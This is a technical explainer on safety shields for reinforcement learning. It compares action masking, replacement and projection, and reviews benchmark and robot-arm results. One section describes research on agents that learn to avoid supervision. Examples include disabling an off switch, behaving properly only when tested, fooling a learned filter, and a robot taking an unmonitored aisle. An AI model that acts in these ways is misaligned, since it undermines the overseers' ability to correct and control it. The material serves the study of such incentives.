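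Software errors can also make the machine perform a different action from the one in the proof. For their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the verified checks into Python by hand, a step that the proof doesn't cover. They point to tools that can compile such models into running code and prove that the translation is correct. Those tools remove translation errors, but a worn brake pad can still make a car stop more slowly than its model predicts.

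## Masking compared with correcting the action afterwards

A program can also check an action after the agent chooses it, and change the action if it fails. The induction proof still applies, because the system carries out only verified actions. Masking and correction differ in which safe action the system carries out and in what the agent learns from it.

### Replacement and projection

Action replacement swaps a failed proposal for a safe action that doesn't depend on what the agent proposed. If φ is the safety function and ψ(s) is the substitute, the executed action is

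a_exec = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The substitute is usually either a random choice from the verified-safe set or a fallback action, such as full braking.

Action projection changes a failed proposal as little as possible:

a_exec = the action b that minimizes distance(a, b), subject to φ(s, b) = 1

If a car's agent proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² and the highest safe value is 0, projection executes 0, the closest safe value. Projection requires a way to measure the distance between actions, which is easy for accelerations but may not exist for actions such as "open door" and "descend".

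*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that both methods often need less computation than masking because the program only has to find one safe action. Masking a list of actions requires checking every one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a fallback may be the only feasible option when the program has too little time to compute the whole safe set.

### How each method changes the executed actions

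Suppose the agent chooses an acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s², and the safety check allows only values up to 0. The current policy assigns 20% probability to values between −4 and −2, 30% to values between −2 and 0, and 50% to unsafe values above 0. The table shows the distribution of executed actions.

| Method | Exactly −4 | Between −4 and −2 | Between −2 and 0 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
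| Random replacement | 0% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Replacement by full braking | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Projection | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Mask that cuts off the unsafe part | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Mask that rescales the range | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Projection moves half of all actions to the boundary of the safe set, and a fallback replaces half of them with full braking. In both cases, the agent therefore gets a lot of experience with one action and much less with the rest. Random replacement spreads the unsafe half evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration but dilutes the agent's learned preferences.

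The first mask in the table works like the masks in games and keeps the two-to-three ratio between the safe parts. The second mask compresses the range from −4 to 4 into the range from −4 to 0, so every choice the agent can make gives a different safe acceleration.

Masking and replacement can produce the same behavior. If the program rejects an unsafe proposal and draws again from the same policy until it gets a safe one, the executed actions follow the same distribution as if the unsafe actions had been masked before sampling.

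### Which action should the agent learn from?

When the program changes an action, its designer has to choose what to store for learning. Suppose the agent proposes 3 m/s², the program executes 0, and the environment returns a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, which they call learning tuples.

| Learning tuple | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3 (proposed) | 1 |
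| Adaption penalty | 3 (proposed) | 1 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0 (executed) | 1 |
| Both | One record for each action | 1 for the executed action, 1 minus a penalty for the proposed one |

The naive tuple is consistent if the correction counts as part of the environment, even though the car never accelerated at 3 m/s². In that altered environment, proposing 3 m/s² makes the car hold its speed. The naive tuple suits on-policy methods such as PPO because the current policy chose the stored action.

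The safe action tuple describes what physically happened, but the stored action may be one the policy would rarely have chosen. Off-policy methods can learn from such data. In PPO, it causes the same kind of error as naive masking. (The naive tuple, despite its name, does not have this problem.)

Krasowski and colleagues tested both tuples on a simulated quadrotor, where scores closer to zero are better. The choice of tuple made a large difference for PPO with discrete actions and random replacement, which scored −0.13 with the naive tuple and −0.42 with the safe action tuple. It made little difference for TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions, which scored −0.19 with the naive tuple and −0.18 with the safe action tuple.

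*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed action and not only on the proposed one. This advice makes sense for TD3, whose critic estimates the value of individual actions. PPO's critic usually estimates only the value of states, so it doesn't take either action as input.

With a mask over a list of actions, the agent executes the action it proposes, so the naive and safe action tuples are identical.

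#### When different proposals have the same result

Projection also hides information from the agent. In the car example, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all lead to an executed action of 0 and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. If the critic learns these values accurately, it rates all three proposals equally, so its slope doesn't push the agent's proposals back toward the safe range.

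A program can instead treat the projection as part of the policy and compute the gradient through it. But if the policy proposes 3 and the projection changes it to 0, a proposal of 2.9 also becomes 0, so the gradient through the projection is zero. With more than one action dimension, the gradient is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two approaches, treating the projection as part of the environment and computing the gradient through it. They prove that both have the same best achievable return. They also prove that the learning updates are identical for methods that sample actions at random and use a critic that values only states, such as A2C, a relative of PPO. The approaches behave differently with TD3, which learns a single action for each state. In tests on four tasks, treating the projection as part of the environment often worked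 better, while several runs that computed the gradient through it failed to converge. An imperfect critic may help the first approach, since its errors can leave some slope where an accurate critic would have none.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for proposing 3 and 0.1 for proposing 1, so the agent again has a reason to move toward the safe range. For A2C, adding the penalty considerably improved results on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved them on managing a building's energy use. It slightly worsened them on a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best action is often near the edge of the safe set. For TD3, combining the gradient through the projection with an additional penalty or loss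 term matched or beat the simpler approach, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

A mask over a list of actions doesn't cause aliasing, because every action the agent can choose is carried out as chosen. The rescaling mask avoids it too, since no two choices lead to the same acceleration.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, random replacement and projection using the same set of verified-safe states. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They tested TD3, SAC (another off-policy method), a deep Q-network (DQN), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, with ten random seeds each.

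None of the protected agents violated the safety rules, as the proof guarantees. Without protection, the three methods with continuous actions still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 on the quadrotor after training. Almost all protected agents earned similar rewards on the pendulum. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average, but the ranking depended on the algorithm. The table gives the scores after training with the naive tuple for four of the five setups.

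| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN, discrete actions | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Masking was best with TD3 and worst with DQN. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between test episodes. For discrete PPO, for example, the standard deviations were 0.16 with replacement and 0.14 with masking, both larger than the gap between the two averages.

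The choice of replacement action also affected performance. Using a fallback action instead of a random safe action raised the score of continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.27 but lowered that of discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.34. In a separate study of energy management that Krasowski and colleagues review, a fallback worked better than random replacement.

Projection moved an unsafe action only to the boundary of the safe set, which often left few safe actions at the next step, so one correction could lead to another. With SAC, projection corrected 52% of actions, compared with 5% for random replacement. Small rounding errors could also prevent the program from finding any solution, so projection still needed a fallback.

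Penalizing the agent whenever the program corrected its action gave the highest average reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. A constant penalty was enough. However, TD3 with random replacement scored slightly lower with the penalty (−0.21) than without it (−0.19). Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and the safe action tuple only with off-policy methods.

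#### Was the comparison fair to masking?

The benchmark's continuous mask was a simple version of the rescaling mask. The safe range for each action had to be independent of the other actions and have the same center as the full range. When the true safe set has a different shape, this kind of mask has to exclude many safe actions.

Later evidence supports this objection. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tested less restrictive masks with PPO and found that they clearly beat random replacement on two tasks and roughly tied with it on two quadrotor tasks. The team also found that a simple box-shaped mask was often impossible to compute for their version of the two-dimensional quadrotor.

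The restrictive mask can't fully explain the benchmark results. Discrete PPO and DQN used ordinary masks over a list of actions and still scored below replacement on average, while TD3 did best with the restrictive mask. Random replacement may have helped some agents by adding exploration. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* cited the benchmark in 2025 as evidence that replacement performs best, but the combined results don't support a general ranking.

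When the list of actions is short, a mask is simple to build and avoids the question of whether to store the proposed action or its replacement. Replacing an unsafe action with a fallback is easier when the program can quickly check a proposed action but can't compute the whole set of safe ones.

### When the agent takes over again

Corrections can also cause trouble after training if the agent relies on memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that had to reach a destination without hitting other aircraft. Its sensors had a limited range and sometimes gave old information or none, so its network kept a running memory of its observations. A pilot or automatic safety system could temporarily take over the steering.

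During an override, the drone's network kept updating its memory with observations from maneuvers it had not chosen. Afterwards, information about the task was harder to recover from the memory, and the risk of a collision went up. The altered memory changed the drone's next actions, and therefore its path and later observations, so the disturbance could continue well after the override ended. Networks that also received information about the interruption performed better, and the best design had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than a standard network with memory.

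A mask doesn't create this mismatch, because the agent always carries out an action it chose. Masking could still lead the agent into unfamiliar situations by blocking actions it would normally take.

### Does the agent learn to avoid corrections?

An agent that earns less when a supervisor steps in may learn to avoid the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed when this happens. Their model, the modified-action MDP, adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

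P_A(a | π, s)

The function gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's plans as well as one who reacts to a single action.

They distinguish two ways an agent might respond. It can steer toward states where its actions are modified less, for example by disabling an off switch, and they call the tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in, for example by behaving well only when tested, which is an adversarial policy incentive. To show that this second incentive can arise in practice, they cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

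Whether an agent responds to having its actions modified depends on how its algorithm estimates future reward. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the next action from its current policy instead of the best available one. When actions are modified, "the next action" could mean either the one the policy selects or the one the system carries out, so there are two versions of Sarsa.

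| Algorithm | How it judges the future | Response to modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes it will take the best action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Uses the next action its policy selects | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the next action actually carried out | Allows for them in later steps but not in the current one |
| Evolution strategies | Compare the total returns of whole policies | Allow for them fully |

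All three value-based algorithms store the executed action here. If the program stored the proposed action instead, as in the naive tuple, even Q-learning would learn to account for the corrections, because they would become part of its environment. The choice of learning tuple can therefore also determine whether the agent learns to avoid its supervisor.

#### Experiments with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the job properly or exploit the flaw. In simulation, completing the job properly earns 0 points and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the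 supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules of the task. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same choices. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. An agent that always chose reality and always did the job properly would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

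But ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. In two other small tasks, the agent could either disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it (in one task) or drink whisky that would make its later actions partly random (in the other). Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer would want an agent to leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but each algorithm treated the two kinds of modification alike.

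#### Does a mask avoid the problem?

A mask fits this model too, and Langlois and Everitt use an equivalent constraint as a simple example.

A mask that depends only on the state removes the incentive to learn an adversarial policy that fools a supervisor, because the agent's policy cannot change which actions are blocked in a given state. But the agent can still gain by moving to states where the mask is less restrictive.

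Suppose a warehouse robot can fetch an item through a main aisle or a longer side aisle. A camera watches the main aisle, and the mask blocks fast driving there whenever the camera detects a person. The side aisle has no camera, so the mask never blocks any action there. The robot earns 10 for driving fast through the main aisle, 6 for driving slowly through it, and 8 for driving at full speed through the side aisle. When people are in the main aisle, a Q-learning agent that includes the mask in its learning target compares 6 with 8 and takes the side aisle.

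This is the same adjustment that improved the agent's plan in Kalweit and colleagues' decision tree. It is also a good choice here if nobody uses the side aisle. But if people walk there, the robot has learned to drive fast in the one place where the mask can't protect them. The higher reward is enough to teach it this, without any notion of avoiding supervision. A penalty for choices the mask would block could make the side aisle even more attractive.

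Masked PPO should respond the same way. Langlois and Everitt didn't test it, but its gradient increases the return the agent receives under the mask, and that return is higher in the side aisle.

Leaving the mask out of the Q-learning target would remove this incentive in principle. The robot would value the main aisle at 10, choose it, and then have to drive slowly for a reward of 6. But the proof that Q-learning ignores modifications doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often, and a hard mask prevents that.

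A better solution in this example is to make the mask strict wherever the camera can't see. If the robot must drive slowly in the side aisle, the longer route earns less than the main aisle, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the camera's view.

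## Masks for continuous actions in robotics

An agent may have to choose a torque for every joint of a robot arm or a thrust for every rotor of a quadrotor. These are real numbers, so there is no list of actions to mark with zeros and ones. An engineer can create a list by rounding, but ten torque levels for each of seven joints make 10 million combinations. Giving each joint its own short list avoids this, but separate masks can't express a rule that involves several joints. Rounding can also exclude the best action, which may lie between two levels.

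An agent with continuous actions usually draws them from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from the policy. The mask has to keep every action inside an allowed region that can change from state to state.

### Rescaling a box

The simplest method is the rescaling mask. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the mask allows −0.2 to 0.2, the program multiplies every choice by 0.2, so 0.5 becomes 0.1. For an allowed range from l to u, the formula is

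a_exec = l + (u − l) · (a + 1) / 2

If the allowed range is −0.6 to 0.2, for example, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.

With several action dimensions, the program rescales each one separately, which works only if the allowed set is a box, and often it isn't. A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has two thrusts. Their sum lifts it and their difference tilts it. Suppose each thrust runs from −1 to 1 and the quadrotor is safe only if the two differ by at most 0.2. The allowed actions form a narrow diagonal strip. The largest box that fits inside is a square with sides of 0.2, which covers about 5% of the strip and leaves the agent almost no choice of lift.

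Stolz and colleagues therefore developed three masks for convex sets, which are sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points.

### The ray mask

The ray mask shrinks every action toward the center c of the allowed set. The program follows a straight line from the center through the chosen action and finds the distance to the edge of the allowed set, d_allowed, and to the edge of the full range, d_full. It then executes

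a_exec = c + (d_allowed / d_full) · (a − c)

Suppose the full range is a square of half-width 1 and the allowed set is a disc of radius 0.5, both centered on zero. The action (0.8, 0) becomes (0.4, 0). The square extends further toward its corners, to a distance of 1.41, so (0.8, 0.8) shrinks more, to about (0.28, 0.28). The mask also changes actions that were already allowed, such as (0.4, 0), which becomes (0.2, 0).

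The policy gradient depends on the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. The ray mask leaves it unchanged. Squeezing actions into a smaller region multiplies the probability density by some factor k, so

log π_exec(a_exec|s) = log π(a|s) + log k

In the box example, k is 5 because the allowed range is a fifth as wide. With the ray mask, k varies with the action and the shape of the allowed set, but it doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so its gradient is zero. PPO can keep using the score of the original choice, whether the programmer treats the mask as part of the policy or the environment.

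This argument holds only if every choice leads to a different executed action, which the ray mask ensures and projection doesn't. The program must also compute the center of the allowed set and the distance to its edge, which usually means solving a small optimization problem at every step. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the straight line from the center to every allowed action stays inside the set, so the set doesn't have to be convex.

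They also found that both methods can weaken the signal their agents learn from. The agents learn in a simulator whose equations can be differentiated, so the program can compute directly how steeply the reward changes with the action. If the allowed set and the full range are balls of radius 0.5 and 1 with the same center, the ray mask halves this slope along the ray, and projection reduces it to zero for unsafe actions.

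Walter and colleagues also proposed a curved version of the ray mask that changes safe actions less. With the same disc and square, the original mask moves (0.2, 0) to (0.1, 0), while the curved mask moves it only to about (0.197, 0). The curved mask moves the unsafe choice (0.8, 0) to about (0.478, 0), close to the edge of the disc. But it moves unsafe choices close together, so the slope there is small again. Walter and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated pendulum, quadrotor and household energy system, with allowed sets computed from models of each system.

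### The generator mask

The generator mask requires the allowed set to be a zonotope, a convex shape defined by a center and several vectors called generators. Its points are all those that can be reached from the center by adding each generator multiplied by a number between −1 and 1:

Z = {c + Gβ : −1 ≤ β_i ≤ 1 for every i}

The policy chooses the list of multipliers β, and the program executes a_exec = c + Gβ, where the columns of the matrix G are the generators.

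For the quadrotor's diagonal strip, the center could be (0, 0) and the generators (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.1). The first multiplier then controls lift and the second controls tilt. If the policy outputs 0.5 and −1, the thrusts are 0.35 and 0.55, which differ by 0.2, the most the mask permits. This zonotope covers about 95% of the strip.

In this example, each action corresponds to a single choice of multipliers, and the score function is unchanged, as with the ray mask. If there are more generators than action dimensions, different multipliers can produce the same action. Stolz and colleagues then compute the score from the action the robot executes. For a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the gradient with respect to the mean is

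Gᵀ (G Σ Gᵀ)⁻¹ (a_exec − c − Gμ)

Suppose a single thrust has two generators, each equal to 0.5, and a center of 0. The multipliers (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) both give a thrust of 0.2. With means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, the formula gives (0.2, 0.2) in both cases. The ordinary gradient would be (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.4), which is right on average but varies more between samples.

The method assumes a normally distributed policy and the same number of generators in every state. Once the program has the zonotope, applying the mask takes only one matrix multiplication. But a complicated shape may need many generators, and the policy has to output a multiplier for each.

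### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of a mask over a list. It sets the density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest:

π_exec(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z(s) if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Z(s) is the probability that an action sampled from the unmasked policy is allowed. Unlike the other two masks, this one preserves the policy's relative probability densities among the allowed actions.

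Drawing an action from the policy's distribution, restricted to the allowed set, is difficult when that set has an irregular shape. Stolz and colleagues used a random walk inside the set. At each step, the program picks a random direction and draws a new point along that line, following the policy's density. With N action dimensions, it takes N³ steps before accepting an action, or 216 steps for six joints.

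The gradient is also a problem. The correct score is

∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log Z(s)

The second term appears because changing the parameters also changes how much of the policy's probability falls inside the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues had no practical way to differentiate Z for a zonotope, so they treated Z as a constant and dropped the term, which leaves naive masking.

For example, suppose a thrust has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mask allows only values from 0 to 1. The allowed draws average about 0.46. If every action earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the shortened gradient averages 0.46 and keeps pushing the mean up. *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) derives the correct score, which subtracts the average of the allowed draws from each action and therefore averages zero.

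#### A better gradient

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, restored the missing term. Z has an exact formula if the allowed set is a box and the policy draws each action dimension independently. For other convex sets, they approximated Z using a box that fits inside the set, a box that encloses it, or a mixture of the two. They also made sampling faster by first making up to 100 ordinary draws and keeping the first allowed one. The random walk starts only if none of those draws is allowed.

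The experiments tested this with PPO and the off-policy method SAC, using ten runs per setup. In simulated two- and three-dimensional tasks where the agent had to get past several obstacles, agents with the shortened gradient learned little or nothing, and the corrected versions did much better. On a simulated quadrotor, however, PPO with a many-sided allowed set did slightly better with the shortened gradient than with the approximations.

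The enclosing box often led to the best returns, even though it was usually the least accurate estimate of Z. The researchers think this is because very small values of Z cause numerical errors, which a slight overestimate helps to avoid.

### Results on four simulated tasks

The original 2024 study compared the three masks with plain PPO and with random replacement, using ten random seeds for each setup. In the reach-avoid task, the agent must cross a plane to a goal and avoid an obstacle on the way. Two other tasks require stabilizing a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and one in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot with six joints learns to walk under a limit on the total power its motors use. The table shows the average return after training.

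| Method | Reach-avoid | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

On the reach-avoid task, only the generator mask had a positive average return. Replacement scored low partly because of the test procedure. Its agents often reached the goal during training but failed once the test removed the randomness from their choices.

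Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking does better than replacement when the allowed set isn't too small. The allowed set averaged 70% of the full range in the reach-avoid task, compared with 28% and 25% in the two quadrotor tasks, where masking and replacement nearly tied. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, because both masks far outscored replacement even though the allowed set was only about 8% of the full range.

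Plain PPO's return on Walker2D was 1.2 because a rule ended the episode whenever an action broke the power limit. Without that rule, its return was 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions respected the limit. The ray mask achieved about 89% of that return while keeping every action within the limit. Results varied so much between runs that even this small difference in return is uncertain.

The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D because its zonotope had 36 generators, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints. The generator mask did better than the ray mask in early experiments with 12 generators.

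#### Computing time

Training on Walker2D took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with plain PPO, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The researchers did not test the distributional mask on Walker2D because training would have taken about 170 times as long as with plain PPO, or roughly 60 hours instead of 21 minutes.

These figures understate how much many safety masks slow training, because Walker2D's power limit is the same in every state. In the reach-avoid task, the program had to compute a new allowed set at every step, and training took about 16 to 36 times as long as plain PPO, depending on the mask. Random replacement took 18 times as long, because it also needs the allowed set.

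### Allowed sets with gaps

Obstacles often split the set of allowed actions into separate pieces. An aircraft flying toward a building can turn left or right, but it would hit the building if it took an action halfway between the two. A convex mask that excludes this action can include only one of the turns.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff describe how the distributional mask could handle such sets. The program covers the allowed set with boxes that don't overlap, picks a box with the probability the policy gives it, and draws an action from inside that box. They worked out the mathematics but didn't test it in training, and the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

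Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, train a network to replace the mask. Before the agent starts learning its task, this network learns to turn arbitrary points into allowed actions and to cover the allowed set evenly, using feedback from a program that checks whether an action is feasible. The agent then learns which points to choose. Neighboring points can produce left and right turns, so the agent can switch between them easily, and a single bell curve over the points can produce both.

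One experiment tested action mapping with PPO on a simulated seven-joint arm surrounded by obstacles. The feasibility program had exact information about the obstacles and checked for collisions one step ahead. Another experiment used SAC on simulated path planning for an airplane, where the program checked 64 points along each proposed path and was only approximately correct. Action mapping did slightly better than projection on the arm and clearly better on the airplane, although each setup had only three runs.

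The network still produces some forbidden actions, so the network alone isn't a hard constraint. For the arm, a final check replaced any remaining forbidden action with standing still, which eliminated the violations and gave the best performance. The airplane had no such fallback because it can't stand still.

*CAMEL* (2025) also gives up the hard constraint, but on purpose. It uses the off-policy method TD3 and takes its action limits from a policy suggested by a language model. Because this advice may be wrong, the agent trains partly with the limits and partly without them.

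### Masks on physical robots

Robots that assemble things can often use a list of discrete actions, because the agent decides which part goes where and ordinary control software works out the movements. *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to plan the construction of Lego models. Its mask allows a brick only if it is in stock, lies within the target shape, doesn't overlap another brick and can be pressed into place. The program also checks whether the forces between bricks balance, so that the structure won't collapse. When a robot does the building, the program also checks that the gripper has room and that the structure can withstand the force of pressing the brick into place.

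The method found a valid building sequence for every one of more than 250 structures, while the best comparable method failed on more than 40. People and robots then built models from the plans. The mask uses the planned structure and a simplified model of the forces, not sensor data, so it can't account for a brick that a robot has pressed in badly.

*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) uses a masked deep Q-network to choose how a physical arm assembles a seven-piece puzzle. The mask removes placements that overlap other pieces, lack support from below, are out of the arm's reach or have no clear path from above. These make up about a fifth of the 3,132 possible placements.

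The studies above tested masks for drones and legged robots only in simulation. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew a physical quadrotor through dense vegetation using a depth camera, but its safety component is a filter rather than a mask.

#### A ray mask on a robot arm

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applies a ray mask to a physical robot arm with seven joints. The policy proposes small changes to the joint angles. A simulator models the arm and the objects around it, and can quickly test whether a given set of joint angles would cause a collision.

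Before each move, the program tests 1,024 random sets of joint angles from a region around the current one. If too many collide, it cuts away the part of the region that contains them and tests again, up to 12 times. It stops when a statistical test indicates, with 99.5% confidence, that less than 2% of the remaining region would cause a collision. The ray mask then shrinks the proposed move toward the arm's current position. If no region passes the test in time, a fallback moves the arm toward the middle of the last region, away from the obstacles.

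The guarantee therefore permits a small risk, and it assumes that the arm's next position is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, which isn't true of a policy that keeps pushing toward an obstacle. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, and the collision rates they measured were well below the limit.

In simulation, an arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered bin. Without protection, it succeeded in 73.3% of episodes but was in collision for 31.3% of the time steps. With the mask, it succeeded in 66.4% and was in collision for 0.04%. With RAIL, an earlier method that intervenes only when the proposed moves would cause a collision, it succeeded in 53.2% and was in collision for 0.8%. The mask changed the arm's moves in 54% of time steps, compared with 23% for RAIL, because a ray mask also shortens safe moves near an obstacle. When the researchers replaced the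 mask's fallback with stopping, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

In tests on the physical arm, a cylinder stood in the robot's usual path, and each setup was run 25 times. Without the mask, the arm hit the cylinder in every run and completed the task in 52% of them. With the mask, it hit nothing and completed the task in 44%. The difference in completion is only two runs, so it could easily be due to chance. Successful runs averaged 97 seconds with the mask and 54 without it. In the masked runs that failed, the policy kept pushing the arm toward the cylinder and the fallback kept pushing it away.

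Both robots' policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the researchers added the mask afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a continuous mask can run fast enough on a physical arm, but it doesn't show how an agent would learn with one. Zero collisions in 25 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11% per run.

Computing the mask requires the positions of objects. In a further test, the program estimated the cylinder's position from a camera and treated the cylinder as 2 millimeters larger to allow for the calculated calibration error. The arm had no collisions in 20 runs. The method assumes that objects stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't yet cover a person reaching into the workspace.

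## Masks that are learned from experience

X-Safe can compute a new mask before each move because its simulator checks for collisions very quickly. Other checks take much longer, and for some tasks nobody has written a program that can tell valid actions from invalid ones, so in these cases the agent has to learn its mask.

A typical example is the robot in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which stacks boxes on a pallet. It picks one of 5 waiting boxes, one of 6 orientations and one of 625 positions, for a total of 18,750 possible actions. A placement is valid if the stack stays up afterward. Rules of thumb about the center of mass can miss the effect of a slightly misplaced box, and running a physics simulator for every placement at every step would be very slow. The researchers therefore trained a network on the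 simulator's results and used its predictions as the mask.

That network had a simulator to label its examples. Other methods learn from what happens when the agent acts.

### Learning from rejected commands

In the text adventure Zork, the player types commands such as "open mailbox", and the game rejects commands that make no sense. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) uses these rejections to train an agent to stop trying such commands, a method called action elimination. One network predicts which commands the game will reject in the current situation. A second network estimates Q-values, and the agent uses only those of the remaining commands, both when it acts and when it computes its learning target.

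Learning the same thing from rewards is possible but takes a lot of data. A rejected command only wastes a turn, so its value is almost as high as that of a useful command, and the agent has to tell the two values apart. In the paper's worst-case estimate, the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.99. The agent sees a refusal immediately and can learn from it without comparing values.

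The agent eliminates an action only if

estimated rejection rate − margin of error > ℓ

where ℓ is the highest rejection rate that a valid action can have. The experiments set ℓ to 0.6. If the estimate is 0.8 with a margin of 0.3, the action stays, because its true rate could be as low as 0.5. Once more data has cut the margin to 0.1, the agent eliminates it.

If the rejection rate is a linear function of known features, then with probability 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, this rule never removes a valid action. It also limits the attempts at an invalid action to 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1, where β controls the width of the margin and u is the lowest rejection rate of any invalid action. The experiments used β = 0.5, which gives a limit of 13 attempts if the game always rejects invalid commands (u = 1). The real agent's features came from a network that kept changing, so the guarantee applied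 only approximately.

In one part of Zork, the agent had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent restricted to 35 hand-picked ones. In the full game, which is worth 350 points, it scored 39 points with 131 commands and 16 points with 1,227. Earlier agents had scored 13.5 points with about 150 commands and 8.8 points with about 500. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) describes an agent that matched the 39-point score in about half the training steps without eliminating actions.

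### Merging actions with the same effect

Most environments give no signal that an action was pointless, so *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2023) compares the effects of actions. If two actions lead to nearly the same distribution of next states, meaning that the KL divergence between the two distributions is below a threshold ε, the mask keeps one action and blocks the other.

Comparing distributions over images directly would take too much computation. The program therefore trains an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the states before and after a step. The inverse model can't distinguish between actions that have the same effect, so the program can use its predictions to calculate how similar two actions are.

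In one test, the agent's list of actions contained up to 32 copies of "right". Ordinary Q-learning slowed down or failed as the number of copies grew, while the masked agent still learned quickly. The program learns the mask without using rewards, so it can reuse the mask for other tasks in the same environment. A mask learned in a maze where the goal was a green box also helped agents that had to find a red ball.

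Zhong and colleagues prove that merging one group of actions lowers the expected return by at most

γ · r_max · √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 10, but the formula allows a loss of 28 at ε = 0.05, the low end of the recommended range. The formula therefore offers little reassurance, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

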